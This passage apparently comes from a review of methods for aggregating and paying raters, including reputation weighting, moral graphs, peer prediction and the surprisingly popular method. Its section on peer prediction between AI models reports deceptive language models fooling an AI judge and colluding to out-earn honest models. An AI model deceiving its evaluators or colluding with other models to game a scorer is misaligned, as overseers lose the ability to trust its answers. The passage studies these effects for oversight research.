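2. Treat the guesses as correct, and estimate how often each rater gives each answer when a particular answer is correct. These rates can show, for example, that a rater often calls safe answers dangerous but rarely makes the opposite mistake.
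3. Use the rates to recalculate the probability that each answer is correct. If raters are equally accurate whichever answer is correct, and both answers are equally likely at the outset, this is the same as a vote with log-odds weights.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The method works well when the majority is usually right and careless raters make scattered mistakes. Careless raters match fewer of the initial guesses, so their ratings get less weight and the next set of guesses improves.

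In the ten-question example, the initial guesses are wrong on the three misleading questions. The second step estimates the pharmacists' accuracy at 66% and everyone else's at 70%. With these figures, the third step chooses A again by 55 to 28, and the method stops. It assigns the wrong dose a probability close to 1, although the original vote was only 65 to 35.

The pharmacists would still be outvoted here even if they had a better record on other questions. Suppose the dose were the only misleading question in a long series. The method would then estimate accuracies close to the true 90% and 70%, but a pharmacist's vote would count for only 2.6 times as much as another rater's, and it would have to count for more than four times as much for B to win. Developers can include gold questions with fixed answers, so that each rater's estimated accuracy depends partly on facts instead of votes.

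### Separating judgment from partisanship

Goyal and colleagues point out a further problem with applying such methods to political material, where raters may agree with the consensus for partisan reasons. Their April 2026 paper proposes quality-sensitive matrix factorization, which adds a reputation to the Community Notes algorithm. The evidence for it therefore comes from ratings of fact-checking notes. Where the standard formula for predicting a rating has the note's cross-group score, the new method has

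rater's quality sensitivity × note's cross-group score.

Quality sensitivity is a number, zero or higher, that describes how strongly a person's ratings respond to a note's quality. The standard algorithm in effect sets it to 1 for everybody. The new method estimates it for each rater, with a penalty that pulls the estimate towards 1, so new raters start with ordinary influence.

To estimate it, the method subtracts the mean, the rater's leniency and the effect of viewpoint from each rating. It then compares what remains with the notes' cross-group scores. Leaving out the penalty, and replacing any negative result with zero,

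quality sensitivity = sum of (remainder × cross-group score) / sum of (cross-group score)².

A rater's sensitivity is 1 if their remainders equal the notes' scores, 0.5 if the remainders are half as large, and close to 0 if they rate at random. The method then recalculates the notes' scores, weighting each rater by their sensitivity, and repeats the process for five rounds.

The method subtracts the effect of viewpoint before weighting raters so that partisans gain no influence from being predictable. Statisticians often give more weight to observations that a model predicts accurately, but that would favor strict partisans and people who call every note helpful, since both are very predictable. When Goyal and colleagues tried this simpler weighting on real data, the most ideologically extreme raters received the most influence.

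The researchers tested their method on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. Sensitivity appears to be a lasting trait. When they randomly split each person's ratings in half and estimated sensitivity from each half, the two estimates correlated at 0.89 for people with at least 500 ratings, but only 0.33 for those with 20 to 50.

The new method also needed 26–40% fewer ratings to match the standard algorithm's accuracy, which could ease the shortage of ratings described earlier. Accuracy here means how close an estimate is to the one the same algorithm made after most of a note's ratings had arrived. The researchers acknowledge that a method could do well on this test by settling quickly on a consistently wrong score.

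They therefore also generated synthetic ratings for notes of known quality. Between 10% and 50% of the simulated raters were bad, meaning that they followed only their ideology, rated at random, or gave every note the same rating. In every test, a randomly chosen good rater had a more than 94% chance of having a higher sensitivity score than a randomly chosen bad one (an AUC above 0.94). When half the raters were bad, the error in the notes' estimated quality was 37% lower than under the standard algorithm.

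This test shows that the method can detect people who ignore quality. But all the good raters had the same true sensitivity, so the test doesn't show that the method can pick out experts among conscientious raters.

The method offered more modest protection against organized attacks. The researchers formed 100 groups of 10 to 80 real, experienced raters and added "not helpful" ratings from each group to good notes from the other side. Measured in squared distance, the targeted notes' scores moved 8% less than under the standard algorithm for the smallest groups and 29–39% less for the larger ones. Even the best result means that scores typically moved only about 22% less in ordinary distance.

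### What happens to a lone expert

When there are no known answers, quality sensitivity measures how well a person's ratings fit an emerging consensus. Suppose an expert rates 20 notes, each with a score of 0.4 or −0.4. The expert matches the consensus on 17 and gives exactly the opposite rating on the other three, because most raters missed an error in each. The expert's sensitivity is (17 − 3) / 20, or 0.7, before the penalty pulls it back towards 1. A rater who matched the consensus on all 20 notes, including the three with errors, would have a sensitivity of 1.

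Goyal and colleagues reply that the expert will gain influence once later ratings prove the expert right, assuming the true information spreads and the note's score moves towards the expert's view. That may happen with a news story that others later investigate. It is less likely with an obscure dose, especially if developers collect all the ratings in a week and never return to the question.

Even an expert who was later proved right would gain little influence. In the real data, the median rater had 1.01 times the standard influence and a rater at the 99th percentile had 1.45 times. If each pharmacist's vote counted 1.45 times in the dose example and everyone else's counted once, A would still win by 65 to 39.5. Developers could weaken the penalty to allow larger differences in influence, but that would also give more influence to anyone who gained a high score dishonestly.

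### Asking which values are wiser

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) object to choosing experts in advance or weighting people by their credentials, because this stops a process from recognizing new expertise. They propose a "moral graph", a map of which values people consider wiser than others in a particular situation. They tested it on 500 Americans with funding from OpenAI.

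Participants chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. A GPT-4 chatbot interviewed them about what to consider in answering it, and summarized each person's value on a card. Participants then read three stories written by GPT-4, each about someone who moved from one value to another, and judged whether that person had become wiser.

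In the Meaning Alignment Institute's *OpenAI x DFT*, the researchers added a link between two values to the graph if most people agreed about the pair, but dropped it if a substantial minority thought it should point the other way. Of the 71 links with enough votes to consider, they dropped only two because of disagreement.

The researchers ranked the values with PageRank, which passes each value's support on to the values judged wiser than it. Suppose 40 people judge value B wiser than value A, and ten others judge value C wiser than B. In a count of direct votes, B beats C by 40 to 10. Under PageRank, B passes its support on to C, so C comes first. A value that few people have considered can win if those who compare it with the favorite prefer it.

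According to the paper's abstract, the process "often" brought experts' values to the top without defining in advance who was an expert. The evidence for this is much narrower, since the researchers looked only at the abortion question and treated relevant life experience as expertise. Using an AI prompt, they found 60 conversations in which participants said they had had an abortion or considered one. These conversations produced 20 distinct values. The most common, "Informed Autonomy", came up in 22% of the conversations, or about 13.

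As the researchers added more participants' judgments, "Informed Autonomy" rose towards the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. So the claim is true of one value on one question, and the result doesn't establish that experience was the cause, since people without that experience may have found the value just as appealing. Nearly four fifths of the experienced participants' conversations produced a different value. GPT-4 also wrote its stories to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and the researchers acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people.

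The process might still help with questions of judgment, where people can recognize good advice they wouldn't have thought of themselves. It would help with the dose only if participants could recognize the right number, and most of our raters could not.

### Earning a reputation and spending it

An attacker can rate honestly until an account has a good reputation and then use it to promote a false answer. In the first weighted vote above, B led by 27 to 13. Someone promoting the wrong dose would need 70 accounts of ordinary weight to reverse that result, but only seven with a pharmacist's weight. Reputation weighting thus makes new fake accounts much less useful to an attacker, but it makes well-established ones much more useful.

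A single lie also lowers an account's weight very little. With α and β at 1, an account with 90 right answers out of 100 has a weight of 2.11. If the developer discovers one false vote and adds it to the record, the weight falls only to 2.03. Hidden gold questions force attackers to answer honestly on any question that might be a test, but an attacker who cares about only one drug can be honest about everything else.

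Goyal and colleagues accept that people could exploit their method in this way. They add that a coordinated group could also shift the notes' scores, which are the standard for judging every rater. They suggest giving recent ratings more weight, so that an old record of honesty counts for less over time. Attackers would then have to keep doing useful work to keep their influence, but so would pharmacists who rate only occasionally.

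The moral graph is vulnerable in a different way, because a few judgments about the leading values can decide which one comes first. The software picks stories related to the value a participant has just described, so attackers could describe a value close to their target and hope to be asked to judge the target. Klingefjord and colleagues designed the process to resist slogans from sincere participants, and they say malicious participants will require other measures.

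### Records that do not transfer between subjects

A good record in one subject is weak evidence of accuracy in another. Suppose only a tenth of the gold questions are medical, and the pharmacists do no better than anyone else on the rest. If the others are right 58% of the time, as in the ten-question example, the pharmacists' overall accuracy is only 61%. Their weight is then 0.46, compared with 0.32 for everyone else, and A wins the dose vote by 21 to 13.

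Separate records for each subject would solve this, but they require many more gold questions. The plain log-odds formula needed 60 questions per rater in Berend and Kontorovich's simulation, so 20 subjects would take 1,200 questions per rater at that rate. A developer could use fewer by setting α and β from a rater's general record, then adjusting the weight as answers in each subject come in. Someone would still have to decide how narrowly to define each subject, since a pharmacist who knows the usual adult dose may not know the dose for a premature baby.

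### Who certifies the experts

Credentials avoid some of these difficulties. A pharmacist's license shows that an outside body has tested its holder, so the developer doesn't need a long rating history or agreement from other raters. But the developer must check that the license is real and decide which credentials count for which questions. Choosing the relevant credentials is fairly easy for questions about drug doses and much harder for advice about abortion, where a doctor, a priest and a woman who has had an abortion may all claim relevant knowledge.

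Goyal and colleagues defend unequal influence by arguing that their method is a way to gather information, not an election, and that weighting people by demonstrated accuracy is standard practice when gathering information. This defense is strong when accuracy is measured against something other than the raters' own consensus. Gold questions measure it against an answer key, so whoever writes the key has more influence than any rater. If the key contains the wrong dose, the method will give more weight to every rater who shares the error and less to the pharmacists.

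## Paying raters with peer prediction

Peer prediction is a way to pay raters when there is no answer key, which gold questions require. It compares each rater's report with other raters' reports and sets payments so that honest, careful work earns the most on average.

Peer prediction can only improve the reports, for instance those from paid raters who click at random or copy what they expect others to say. A separate rule must then combine the reports to choose the winning answer. If all 100 raters in the dose example are already reporting honestly, peer prediction changes nothing, and a majority vote still selects the wrong dose by 65 to 35.

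### Why paying for agreement rewards guessing

The simplest scheme pays two raters whenever their reports match. In 2004, Luis von Ahn and Laura Dabbish built a computer game this way: two players described the same image and scored if their words matched. Lehmann (2024) calls such schemes disguised guessing games in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, a review of more than 25 ways to reward reports that nobody can verify. A player who recognizes an Iberian lynx is more likely to score by typing "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

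Suppose raters label AI answers "safe" or "dangerous", and on average they call 20% dangerous. A rater who notices a danger thinks there is a 40% chance that another rater noticed it too, while a rater who notices nothing thinks there is a 15% chance that another rater noticed a danger. If the developer pays raters for agreeing with each other, the rater who noticed the danger has a 40% chance of being paid for calling the answer dangerous and a 60% chance for calling it safe.

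Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a solution in 2005, which they called peer prediction. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, compare it to a bet on what another rater will say:

1. A rater reports a label.
2. The developer uses the report to predict what a randomly chosen peer will say. In the example, the predicted chance of "dangerous" is 40% if the rater said "dangerous" and 15% if the rater said "safe".
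3. The developer pays the rater according to how well this prediction fits the peer's actual report.

The payment must follow a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster expects to earn the most by giving their true belief. One such rule uses logarithms:

payment = ln(predicted probability of the peer's report / its probability before the rater reported).

If a rater's report raises the predicted probability of the peer's answer from 0.5 to 0.8, the rater earns ln(1.6), or about 0.47. If the report lowers it to 0.3, the rater loses about 0.51.

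Here are the payments for the safety labels. The last column shows the average payment for a rater who noticed a danger and so expects 40% of peers to say "dangerous".

| Rater's report | Peer says "dangerous" | Peer says "safe" | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dangerous" | +0.69 | −0.29 | +0.10 |
| "Safe" | −0.29 | +0.06 | −0.08 |

The rater now earns more by answering honestly, even though they expect most peers to disagree, because a match on a rare label pays much more than a match on a common one.

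The developer has to know the three percentages in advance, and the raters have to believe them. These beliefs about how people's reports are related are called the shared prior. A developer rarely knows it, and much of the later research tries to do without it.

### When raters gain by lying together

The 2005 method has a truthful equilibrium, meaning a rater who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Strategyproofness is a stronger guarantee, because it makes honesty the best choice whatever the other raters do.

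A payment rule can have equilibria besides the truthful one. Suppose all the raters call every answer safe without reading it. Each earns 0.06 per answer, while honest raters average about 0.03, and a rater who says "dangerous" when the others say "safe" loses 0.29. If they all say "dangerous", each earns 0.69. Economists call these equilibria uninformative, because the reports no longer depend on the answers. Researchers therefore look for "strongly truthful" rules, which *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) defines as those where no equilibrium pays a rater more than the honest one.

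In a 2014 experiment on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, people played a simple version of the game for many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would pay. According to Lehmann, they quickly began to coordinate on false reports, which paid better than honest ones, and people who received a fixed fee were more truthful. This setup made cheating unusually easy, though. Kong and colleagues add that nobody had told the players about the honest equilibrium, and that telling the truth took almost no effort. A fixed fee looks worse when honest work is hard, because a rater can collect it without doing the work.

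Another experiment that Lehmann describes tested effort directly. Participants guessed which of two boxes the experimenters had chosen, and could do extra unpaid tasks to see marbles from that box. People paid by betting on one another's guesses did more of these tasks than people on a fixed fee, but fewer than people paid for being right. The extra effort made their guesses more accurate. Unusually, the researchers explained the payments in full. In many other studies, participants were only told that honest answers would earn the most. That statement makes people more honest by itself, so those studies provide little evidence about the payment rules. It may also be untrue, since honesty pays best only if others are honest too. Lehmann concludes that the evidence is still too sparse and weak to recommend using these methods.

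In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh designed a scoring rule that doesn't reward lazy agreement, and *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) extended it to questions with more than two possible answers. Raters label many similar items. A rater earns one point for matching a peer's label on the same item, and loses one for matching the peer's label on a different item. If everybody always says "safe", the gain and the loss cancel and everyone earns nothing. In the example, the rater who noticed a danger averages 0.4 − 0.2 = +0.2 by saying so, and 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 by calling the answer safe. The developer doesn't need to know any of the percentages.

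But raters can also coordinate on something they all notice. Suppose half of the answers are short, and all the raters call short answers dangerous and long ones safe. Two raters then always agree when they rate the same answer, and agree half the time when they rate different answers. Each earns 0.5 per answer, while honest raters average 0.08. They don't need to conspire if judging by length is a common habit.

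Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that this problem is general. When raters can see such cues, which take little effort to observe, no rule that depends only on their reports can guarantee that the honest equilibrium pays them at least as much as every other equilibrium, unless the developer already knows how the reports are related. Ghafouri and colleagues note a related problem in surveys, where people without a settled opinion may form one from contextual cues. If a cue affects everyone in the same way, peer prediction would pay for the resulting agreement as if it reflected real opinions.

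Gao and colleagues recommend checking some reports against those of a trusted evaluator, such as a teaching assistant when students grade one another's essays. Raters receive a payment based on their agreement with the evaluator on randomly chosen items, and a fixed amount for the rest. If the checks are frequent enough, honesty is the best strategy whatever the other raters do. The researchers proved that adding peer prediction requires more checks, not fewer, for every applicable method they knew of. A developer who can have pharmacists check some answers may therefore do better without peer prediction.

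### The bonus-penalty rule for comparisons

Subtracting matches on different items works only if the items are statistically alike, but comparisons between answers are related to one another. Someone who prefers A to C and C to B will probably prefer A to B. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to pay raters who compare pairs of answers.

Suppose rater 1 compares A with B. The developer picks a third answer, C, and finds two other raters, one who compared C with B and one who compared C with A. Let s₁ be +1 if rater 1 chose A and −1 if rater 1 chose B. Let s₂ be +1 if the second rater preferred C to B, and s₃ be +1 if the third preferred C to A, with −1 for the opposite choices. Rater 1 receives

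payment = s₁s₂ − s₁s₃.

The first term is a bonus for matching the second rater, and the other is a penalty for matching the third.

| The other two raters' choices | Payment for choosing A | Payment for choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| A over C, and C over B | +2 | −2 |
| C over both | 0 | 0 |
| Both over C | 0 | 0 |
| B over C, and C over A | −2 | +2 |

Rater 1 therefore gains when the others' choices put C between A and B in the order rater 1 reported.

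The method assumes strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if most people prefer A to C and most prefer C to B, then an even larger majority prefers A to B. The Bradley–Terry formula has this property. The method also assumes that raters are alike and have no idea which answer is better before they look. A rater who then prefers A to B has some evidence that A is good and B is bad, and so should expect C to do better against B than against A.

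Under these assumptions, and with at least three answers and three raters, Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is the only best response when everyone else is honest. They also prove that no other equilibrium in which all raters follow the same strategy pays more. The only one that pays as much is the one in which everyone reports the opposite of what they think. If everyone reports without looking at the answers, the average payment is zero. The developer may have to collect extra comparisons so that each rater has suitable peers, but never more than six times the original number.

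The theorem does not rule out equilibria in which raters follow different strategies. Chen and colleagues consider these unlikely because they would require complex coordination. Easily noticed cues, such as length, are a more serious threat, since each rater in the model has only one impression of a pair. If everyone picks the longer answer, the length of a randomly chosen C falls between the other two a third of the time. Each rater earns 2 in those cases, for an average of 0.67, which is more than honest raters earn if they sometimes disagree.

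Chen and colleagues tested the rule on 249 people's existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi, calculating what each person would have earned from comparisons based on their ranking. More than 75% would have had a positive average payment, compared with about half if everybody had answered at random. The researchers chose these 249 women, who were of similar age and mostly from the same part of Japan, partly to avoid serious violations of transitivity. The rule also held up in additional tests with less similar people.

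The other test used a version of the rule for social networks. This version pays people for matching a friend's answer and penalizes them for matching the answer of someone who isn't a friend. The data covered 1,892 users of the music site Last.fm. When the question was whether a user listened to Lady Gaga, honest reports earned 0.37 on average and random ones earned close to zero.

Both tests show that the rule can distinguish real opinions from random clicks. Neither involved paying anyone, so they don't show whether people would try to game the rule, or succeed. The theory also assumes that raters care only about the payment, but a seller of quack remedies would give up a few cents to promote the wrong dose.

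### Raters who want a bonus

These guarantees concern average payments, but raters may not value every extra dollar equally. Many employers pay a bonus only to people who score above a threshold, which can make a risky lie attractive.

One established rule pays for each match in inverse proportion to how common the label is. In the safety example, a match on "dangerous" pays 5 and a match on "safe" pays 1.25. An honest rater averages 1.25 per answer, while someone who always says "dangerous" averages only 1. But always saying "dangerous" raises the chance of getting the top payment on an answer from 8% to 20%. A rater who values only the top payment therefore does better by calling everything dangerous.

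Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) set a stricter standard in *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*. When the other raters are honest, a rater must be at least as likely to reach any given score by being honest as by using any other strategy. Honesty is then the best choice for anyone who prefers a higher score, however much they value the increase. They found that no existing method meets this standard without strong assumptions.

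A simple remedy is to turn each rater's score into lottery tickets. With only one prize, raters do best by maximizing their chance of winning it, which means maximizing their average score. But a single lottery makes pay depend heavily on luck, so careful work has less effect on what a rater receives. Dividing the questions into batches and holding a lottery for each reduces this problem.

The researchers also propose "enforced agreement" for questions with two possible labels. The developer fixes how many times each label should appear in a rater's work. If the target is 20 "dangerous" labels in 100 and a rater submits only five, the developer changes 15 randomly chosen "safe" labels to "dangerous" before scoring the rater by plain agreement, so calling everything safe no longer helps. In simulations based on real labels, this method with a threshold bonus needed the smallest budget to get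 a given level of effort. It doesn't meet the strict standard when there are more than two labels.

### Scoring written reasons

Raters can also explain their judgments in words. There are far too many possible texts for a developer to work out how likely one rater's text is given another's, but a language model can estimate this. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) score a review by how much it helps a language model predict another person's review of the same item.

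Two reviews can resemble each other just because both repeat the item's description. One version of the method therefore counts only how much one review helps predict the other beyond what a summary, such as a paper's abstract, already does. The researchers also have a language model rewrite the reviews in a standard style, so reviewers earn nothing for sounding alike.

On reviews from an AI conference, human reviewers scored higher on average than GPT-4, which scored higher than the weaker GPT-3.5. Subtracting the summary's contribution widened the gap between the human and GPT scores. Scores also fell when the researchers removed information from conference reviews and from Yelp restaurant reviews. As with the sushi rankings, the reviewers weren't paid by the method and had no reason to game it.

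### Peer prediction between AI models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply the idea to reports that come from AI models instead of human raters. Several models answer the same question, and another model, which may be much weaker, does the scoring:

1. The scorer estimates the probability of one model's answer, the target.
2. It reads another model's answer, the source, and estimates the probability of the target again.
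3. The source earns the logarithm of the second probability minus the logarithm of the first, which is the same payment as in the logarithmic rule above.
4. The models exchange roles until each has been the source for the others, and each answer's score is its average as a source.

Scoring the answers never requires deciding which one is correct. To train a model, the researchers use the highest-scoring answer to each question as the chosen answer and the lowest-scoring one as the rejected answer.

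Qiu and colleagues state two theorems. In the first, all the models have the same prior. Honest answers then form an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium gives any model a higher reward. The second allows the priors to differ, as long as they come from the same population and the differences are bounded. Honesty is then approximately an equilibrium if there are enough answering models and enough scorers, because a lie tailored to one audience will fail with others. Both theorems concern a model that deceives alone, not a group that colludes.

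In the main training experiment, the researchers first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers ranked by peer prediction. The answers came from four copies of the model, one of which had instructions to deceive. The scorer had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth as many as the models it scored. This training recovered most of the lost accuracy and worked better than using an AI judge, even one with 7 billion parameters.

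A model that knows more can fool an AI judge that rates its answers directly. When the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size, the judge's ratings identified honest answers less reliably than random guessing. Peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain that a capable scorer can often predict the target by solving the question itself, so the source makes little difference. A weak scorer has to rely on the source, so an honest source helps it much more and a deceptive one hurts it much more.

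The advantage disappears when the scorer is large. In another test, models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters answered questions, and the researchers measured the correlation between the answers' scores and their correctness.

| Parameters of the scorer or judge | Peer prediction | AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0.135 billion | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
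| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

With the largest scorer, peer prediction tended to give wrong answers higher scores than right ones. All of these correlations are low, partly because an answer is either right or wrong while its score can take any value. When the researchers averaged the results by subject, the correlation between scores and accuracy was 0.66 in science, technology, engineering and mathematics but 0.33 elsewhere. It was close to zero in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge. They suspect the models' priors differ more outside the sciences.

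Collusion remained a problem. In one test with four models and a 7-billion-parameter scorer, a single deceptive model earned less than the honest ones, but when two or three models were deceptive, they earned more. A scorer with 0.36 billion parameters was less vulnerable to collusion, though its results were mixed when three of the four models were deceptive.

The study is good evidence that a weak scorer can extract a useful signal from stronger models' answers, but much weaker evidence about human raters. Training can adjust a model until it earns high scores, whether or not it understands the rule, but people have to understand the payment or trust the developer's description of it. They also get tired and can talk to one another. The models wrote answers of 300 to 1,000 words that included their reasoning, whereas a human rater may only click on A or B. The 65 raters who chose the wrong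 dose made an honest mistake, but because they shared it, their reports still predict one another well, much as the deceptive models' answers did when those models were in the majority.

### When rare knowledge earns a reward

Qiu and colleagues give a reason to expect peer prediction to favor experts. Someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, but someone who falls for the trick can't predict what an expert will say. A better-informed report should therefore help predict other people's reports.

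The Iberian lynx suggests the opposite. If no peer has the same knowledge as a rater, reporting it doesn't help predict what peers report, and a report that most peers contradict can even lose the rater money. In the dose example, only 34 of a pharmacist's 99 peers chose B, so a pharmacist paid for agreement would do better to choose A.

The bonus-penalty rule doesn't fix this if the pharmacist knows how others will vote. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to a third answer, C, and 60% prefer C to B. Choosing A then earns 0.4 on average, and choosing B, which has the correct dose, loses 0.4. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes that raters treat their own preference as evidence of other people's, whereas a pharmacist who sees the wrong dose knows that most people won't notice it.

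Each argument is right about a different kind of report. An expert who can only click on B can't also report that most people will choose A, so she gets no credit for knowing it. Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, design payments for reports that include both a rater's own answer and what she expects others to answer. They use the example of which US state is closest to Africa. The answer is Maine, but most people say Florida, and people who know the right answer usually also know that others will say Florida. The method depends on better-informed raters knowing what less-informed ones believe.

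Raters give their own answer and may add what someone with less knowledge or less time would say. The developer then pays separately for each level of information, but only for what it adds to the levels below. In the dose example, the lower level might be the answer's tone and the higher level might be the dose. Anyone can predict how others will judge the tone. Once the payment has accounted for tone, only someone who checked the dose can predict what a pharmacist will say about it.

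Kong and Schoenebeck consider a case where students grade essays. Good writing and good ideas usually go together, so a grader who checks only the length and the writing supplies nearly 99% as much information about other graders' reports as one who also judges the ideas. Ordinary peer prediction would pay them almost the same. But when the payment counts only the information a report adds about the ideas, the careful grader supplies 2.8 times as much as the other. Both amounts of information are tiny, so the developer has to give this part of the payment more than 700 times the weight on writing. The careful grader then earns 5 and the other 1.86, which is just enough to justify the extra effort for students who grade efficiently. But with such a large weight, a small error in estimating the information would cause a large error in pay.

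The method also requires at least two raters at the highest level, because each pharmacist's report has to predict another pharmacist's report. A lone expert earns nothing for knowledge that nobody else reports. Two pharmacists are easy to find among 100 raters, but developers often collect only a few ratings per answer. If a tenth of raters are pharmacists, the chance that at least two of them rate a given answer is about 3% with three raters per answer and 26% with ten.

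A developer who knows who the experts are can use them as the peers. Lehmann describes a trial in which 1,284 people made forecasts. Some were told that they would earn the most by predicting the forecasts of people with an excellent record. They forecast about as accurately as people paid according to what happened, and spent as much time. Ordinary raters who expect the developer to compare them with a pharmacist likewise have a reason to look up the dose. A pharmacist who knows something the other pharmacists don't would still have little reason to report it.

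Kong and Schoenebeck also describe a version that doesn't need a list of experts or levels. Raters judge many items, and the developer groups reports that predict one another. One group ranks above another if its members can also give the other group's answers. In theory this could identify the pharmacists from their reports alone, but Kong and Schoenebeck had not tested it on people.

Ten believers in a quack remedy could pass the same test. They agree with one another and know what most people think of the remedy, while most people can't predict the details of their beliefs. The method would rank them above the majority and pay them as experts. Kong and Schoenebeck acknowledge a similar weakness. Raters could collude on something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word, and it would look like specialized knowledge because nobody else would think to predict it.

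## Answers that are more popular than raters expect

A pharmacist who notices a wrong dose can often predict that most other raters will miss it. The surprisingly popular method uses such predictions. Each rater gives an answer and predicts how the whole group will vote. The answer that gets more votes than the average prediction wins, even if most raters voted against it.

*A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) illustrates the method with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large and famous city, and they expect nearly everyone to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg expect to be outvoted. The correct answer, "no", therefore gets more votes than people predict.

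### Applying the method to the wrong dose

Suppose a developer asks our 100 raters, "Is the dose in answer A correct?", and they split 65 to 35 as before.

| Rater's own answer | Raters | Average forecast for "yes" | Average forecast for "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 65 | 85% | 15% |
| No | 35 | 75% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 81.5% | 18.5% |

Only 65% of raters say yes, compared with a forecast of 81.5%. "No" gets 35%, which is more than its forecast of 18.5%, so it wins and the developer can reject the wrong dose.

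Adding up a score for each rater gives the same result. The score is the rater's vote, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", minus the rater's forecast for "yes". "Yes" wins if the total is above zero. Each "yes" voter adds 1 − 0.85 = 0.15, and each "no" voter adds 0 − 0.75 = −0.75. The total is 9.75 − 26.25 = −16.5, so "no" wins. A "no" vote counts five times as much as a "yes" vote, even though the developer has no gold questions and doesn't know who the pharmacists are.

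### Why an informed minority expects to lose

As Prelec told Scientific American in *Hive Mind*, the expert usually knows what the non-expert will think.

People also treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, cite an experiment in which researchers asked students whether they would walk around campus wearing a sign that read "Repent". Willing students predicted that 61% of other students would do it, while unwilling students predicted 30%.

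Suppose raters know that about 91% of them would approve an answer with a correct dose, and 65% would approve an equally convincing answer with a wrong one. They don't know whether this dose is correct, so each rater forecasts the approval rate by averaging 91% and 65%, weighted by how likely they think each case is. A "yes" voter who thinks there is a 77% chance that the dose is right forecasts 85% approval, while a "no" voter who puts that chance at 39% forecasts 75%.

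Anyone who isn't certain the dose is wrong forecasts a "yes" vote above 65%. If the dose is wrong, the actual "yes" vote is 65%, below the average forecast, and if it is right, the vote is 91%, above the average forecast. In both cases the correct answer is the "surprisingly popular" one, meaning it gets more votes than people predicted.

Asking raters how confident they are would not be enough. In this example, "yes" voters are 77% sure and "no" voters only 61% sure, so weighting votes by confidence would increase the wrong answer's lead. Prelec and colleagues prove that no rule based only on votes and confidence can always find the correct answer, even if every rater reasons perfectly.

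Their proof that the surprisingly popular method succeeds, for questions with two possible answers, makes several assumptions:

- Raters report honestly and update their beliefs correctly, by Bayes' rule.
- They share the same background knowledge, including how the vote would divide if each answer were correct.
- Once the truth is fixed, each rater's private evidence is independent of everyone else's and comes from the same distribution.
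- There are so many raters that chance has no effect on the totals.
- Not everyone votes for the correct answer.

"Correct" here means best supported by the raters' combined evidence. The second assumption is especially hard to meet for AI answers, because a rater who has never thought about dosing errors can't know how many people would overlook one. With three or more answers, several can get more votes than predicted, and the researchers use a more complicated formula that also includes how each answer's supporters expect the others to vote.

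### The original experiments

Prelec and colleagues tested the method on 490 items. Three groups, mainly students at MIT and Princeton, each judged whether 50 statements about US state capitals were true. Thirty-nine online workers answered 80 trivia questions, and 25 dermatologists judged whether skin lesions in 80 images were malignant. A group of 20 art professionals and a group of 20 graduate students each judged whether 90 artworks cost more than $30,000.

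The method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. On the items where raters also stated their confidence, it made 35.8% fewer errors than majority voting and 24.2% fewer than confidence-weighted voting. It also made 22.2% fewer errors than a rule that picks the answer with the highest average confidence, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

The majority was often wrong on these questions, so the method had many errors to correct. Every statement about a capital named the state's largest city, as in the Philadelphia example. The researchers also chose the trivia questions so that about half were ones most people had answered wrong in pilot tests. Developers whose raters are usually right have less to gain from the method.

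The method reduced errors by 48% for state capitals but only 14% for trivia. The average forecast was between 40% and 60% for 81% of the trivia questions, compared with 22% of the items in the other studies. If everyone forecasts 50%, the method gives the same answer as majority voting. In the dose example, the wrong answer would win if 53 of the 100 raters, drawn proportionally from both sides, entered 50% without thinking about the forecast.

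The art study shows that the surprisingly popular method can also correct a bias that experts share. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of saying it cost more than $30,000, but a majority said so only 10% of the time. Most of them started from the reasonable assumption that expensive works are rare, and a majority vote counted that assumption once per person. The method lowered the share of votes needed to call a work expensive from 50% to about 25%. Raters who assume that AI answers are usually safe could have a similar bias.

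### Estimating expertise from votes and forecasts

McCoy and Prelec turned the idea into a statistical model that treats each vote and forecast as a noisy result of the reasoning described above and calculates the probability of each answer. When used on one question at a time, it made 27% fewer errors than majority voting on the same 490 items. Its choices didn't differ significantly from the simpler method's, but it also gives probabilities, which could help a developer decide which answers to have an expert check.

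When the same people answer many questions, the model can also estimate each rater's expertise. If an ordinary rater has probability p of receiving the evidence that points to the correct answer, a rater with expertise e, between 0 and 1, has probability

p + e(1 − p).

On a hard question where p is 0.4, someone with an expertise of 0.5 would receive the right evidence 70% of the time. Across 220 participants, estimated expertise correlated with actual accuracy at 0.79. Using many questions together improved the model's answers, but only slightly except in two of the state-capital studies.

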